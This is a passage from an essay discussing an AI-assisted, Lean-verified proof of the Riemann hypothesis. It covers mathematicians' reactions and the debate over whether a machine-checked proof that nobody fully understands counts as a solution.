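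The thirteen statements that together imply the Riemann hypothesis are a decomposition, and nobody had one like it before October. But people extracted it from a finished proof, as with a blueprint, and proving the statements is still almost all of the work. In the First Proof tests, the system usually couldn't prove a lemma that contained the whole difficulty. Here a complete proof exists, so it should be possible to fill every gap if the draft matches the code.

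No checker can confirm that a prose version of the proof matches the Lean version. Torres describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Someone who uses a language model to turn Lean into prose could introduce the same kind of mismatch, and specialists would have to find it by reading.

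### Having a proof and understanding it

Alpöge's announcement does little to help specialists. One told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Some mathematicians thought he should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford University told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Conrad had spent months reading a rival proof, a 940-page draft that a former student, Alessandro Masullo, wrote without AI. Masullo's draft appeared on the same day, a year earlier than planned, and within hours readers were using AI models to report problems in it.

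In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), disagreed with Conrad and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He argued that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but that this is no longer true. He borrowed a comparison from Litt's February essay to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book and therefore a proof of every provable theorem. In Calegari's version, Alpöge found one of these books and took it down from the shelf. Calegari later agreed with a critic that this makes Alpöge sound too passive, and wrote that he didn't know how to judge the achievement.

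The library also illustrates why the existence claim settles so little, since somebody still has to find the right book. Calegari is more interested in what comes next. He ends his post with "Now the work on RH can begin" because he sees understanding as the goal of mathematics.

A reader replied to Conrad that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands all of its proof. This only partly helps Alpöge. The classification proof is spread over hundreds of papers by many people, and each part had an author who could explain it, whereas some parts of the new proof may never have had such an author.

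The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had described this situation in September, when they wrote about Navier–Stokes in *After Math*. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which gives people ideas they can share and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could write a complicated logical proof without first grasping why the theorem was true. In their view, a problem is solved only when mathematicians have both, and a checked proof without the ideas is merely an answer. After Alpöge's release, they applied this to the Riemann hypothesis in an essay headlined *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

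Whether to call it a solution is partly a matter of definition. But they are right that the thousands of papers that assumed the hypothesis gain only certainty from the proof. To prove something new with the method, a number theorist has to understand it. Calling the proof "empty" could still turn out to be premature. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a talk on the proof by Thorne, of Cambridge, nearly overfilled the lecture theatre, so many people want to extract the ideas.

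### A long chain of steps, or a framework nobody has extracted yet

One possible explanation for the absence of the expected framework is that an AI that has read the literature of every field can join thousands of known results together, where a person would need a unifying idea. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further than any person could. Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. Of the five, the Riemann proof covers the most fields (12) and has the highest share of links between steps in different fields (29%).

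The breadth is real, although Zador's sorting was automatic and rough. The comparison with brute force is weaker. Deep Blue rejected most of the positions it examined, whereas a finished proof contains only what its authors kept. A proof's length need not reflect the size of the search that produced it, so we can infer little from the 17 million lines about how Claude found the argument.

On the other reading, the proof contains a framework that people have yet to describe. The plan fits into three steps, and the central device has the clear purpose of replacing derivatives with lifts. The same method handles every Dirichlet L-function as well as zeta, and Alpöge expects it to extend further. The cut to 76,000 lines also makes it much harder to argue that the proof succeeded through sheer length.

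The second reading seems more likely to be right, but most of the framework is probably old. If Tao's first impression holds up, the language for stating the lemmas came mainly from the Langlands program, which number theorists have been building since the 1960s. Alpöge and Claude added a way to carry out Stepanov's argument in that language. That would be a new connection between areas, which Tao had allowed for in March as an alternative to a new type of mathematics. In that case the proof is quite strong evidence that AI can help find a proof specialists had missed for decades within an existing framework, but little evidence that it can create a framework on Grothendieck's scale.

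Rubinstein's 13 hypotheses offer a fairly direct test. If number theorists can prove each one in a way that makes the next seem natural, and can explain why the chain should have √X lifts rather than another number, then there was a framework to extract. It would be even better evidence if they used the lifts to prove theorems that Alpöge and Claude never considered, as Alexeev and colleagues did with the walk from Erdős problem 1196. If the ceiling still depends on many unrelated estimates after specialists have done their best to simplify it, the first reading will look better. That could take a long time to establish, given that the four-colour theorem has gone 50 years without a conceptual proof.
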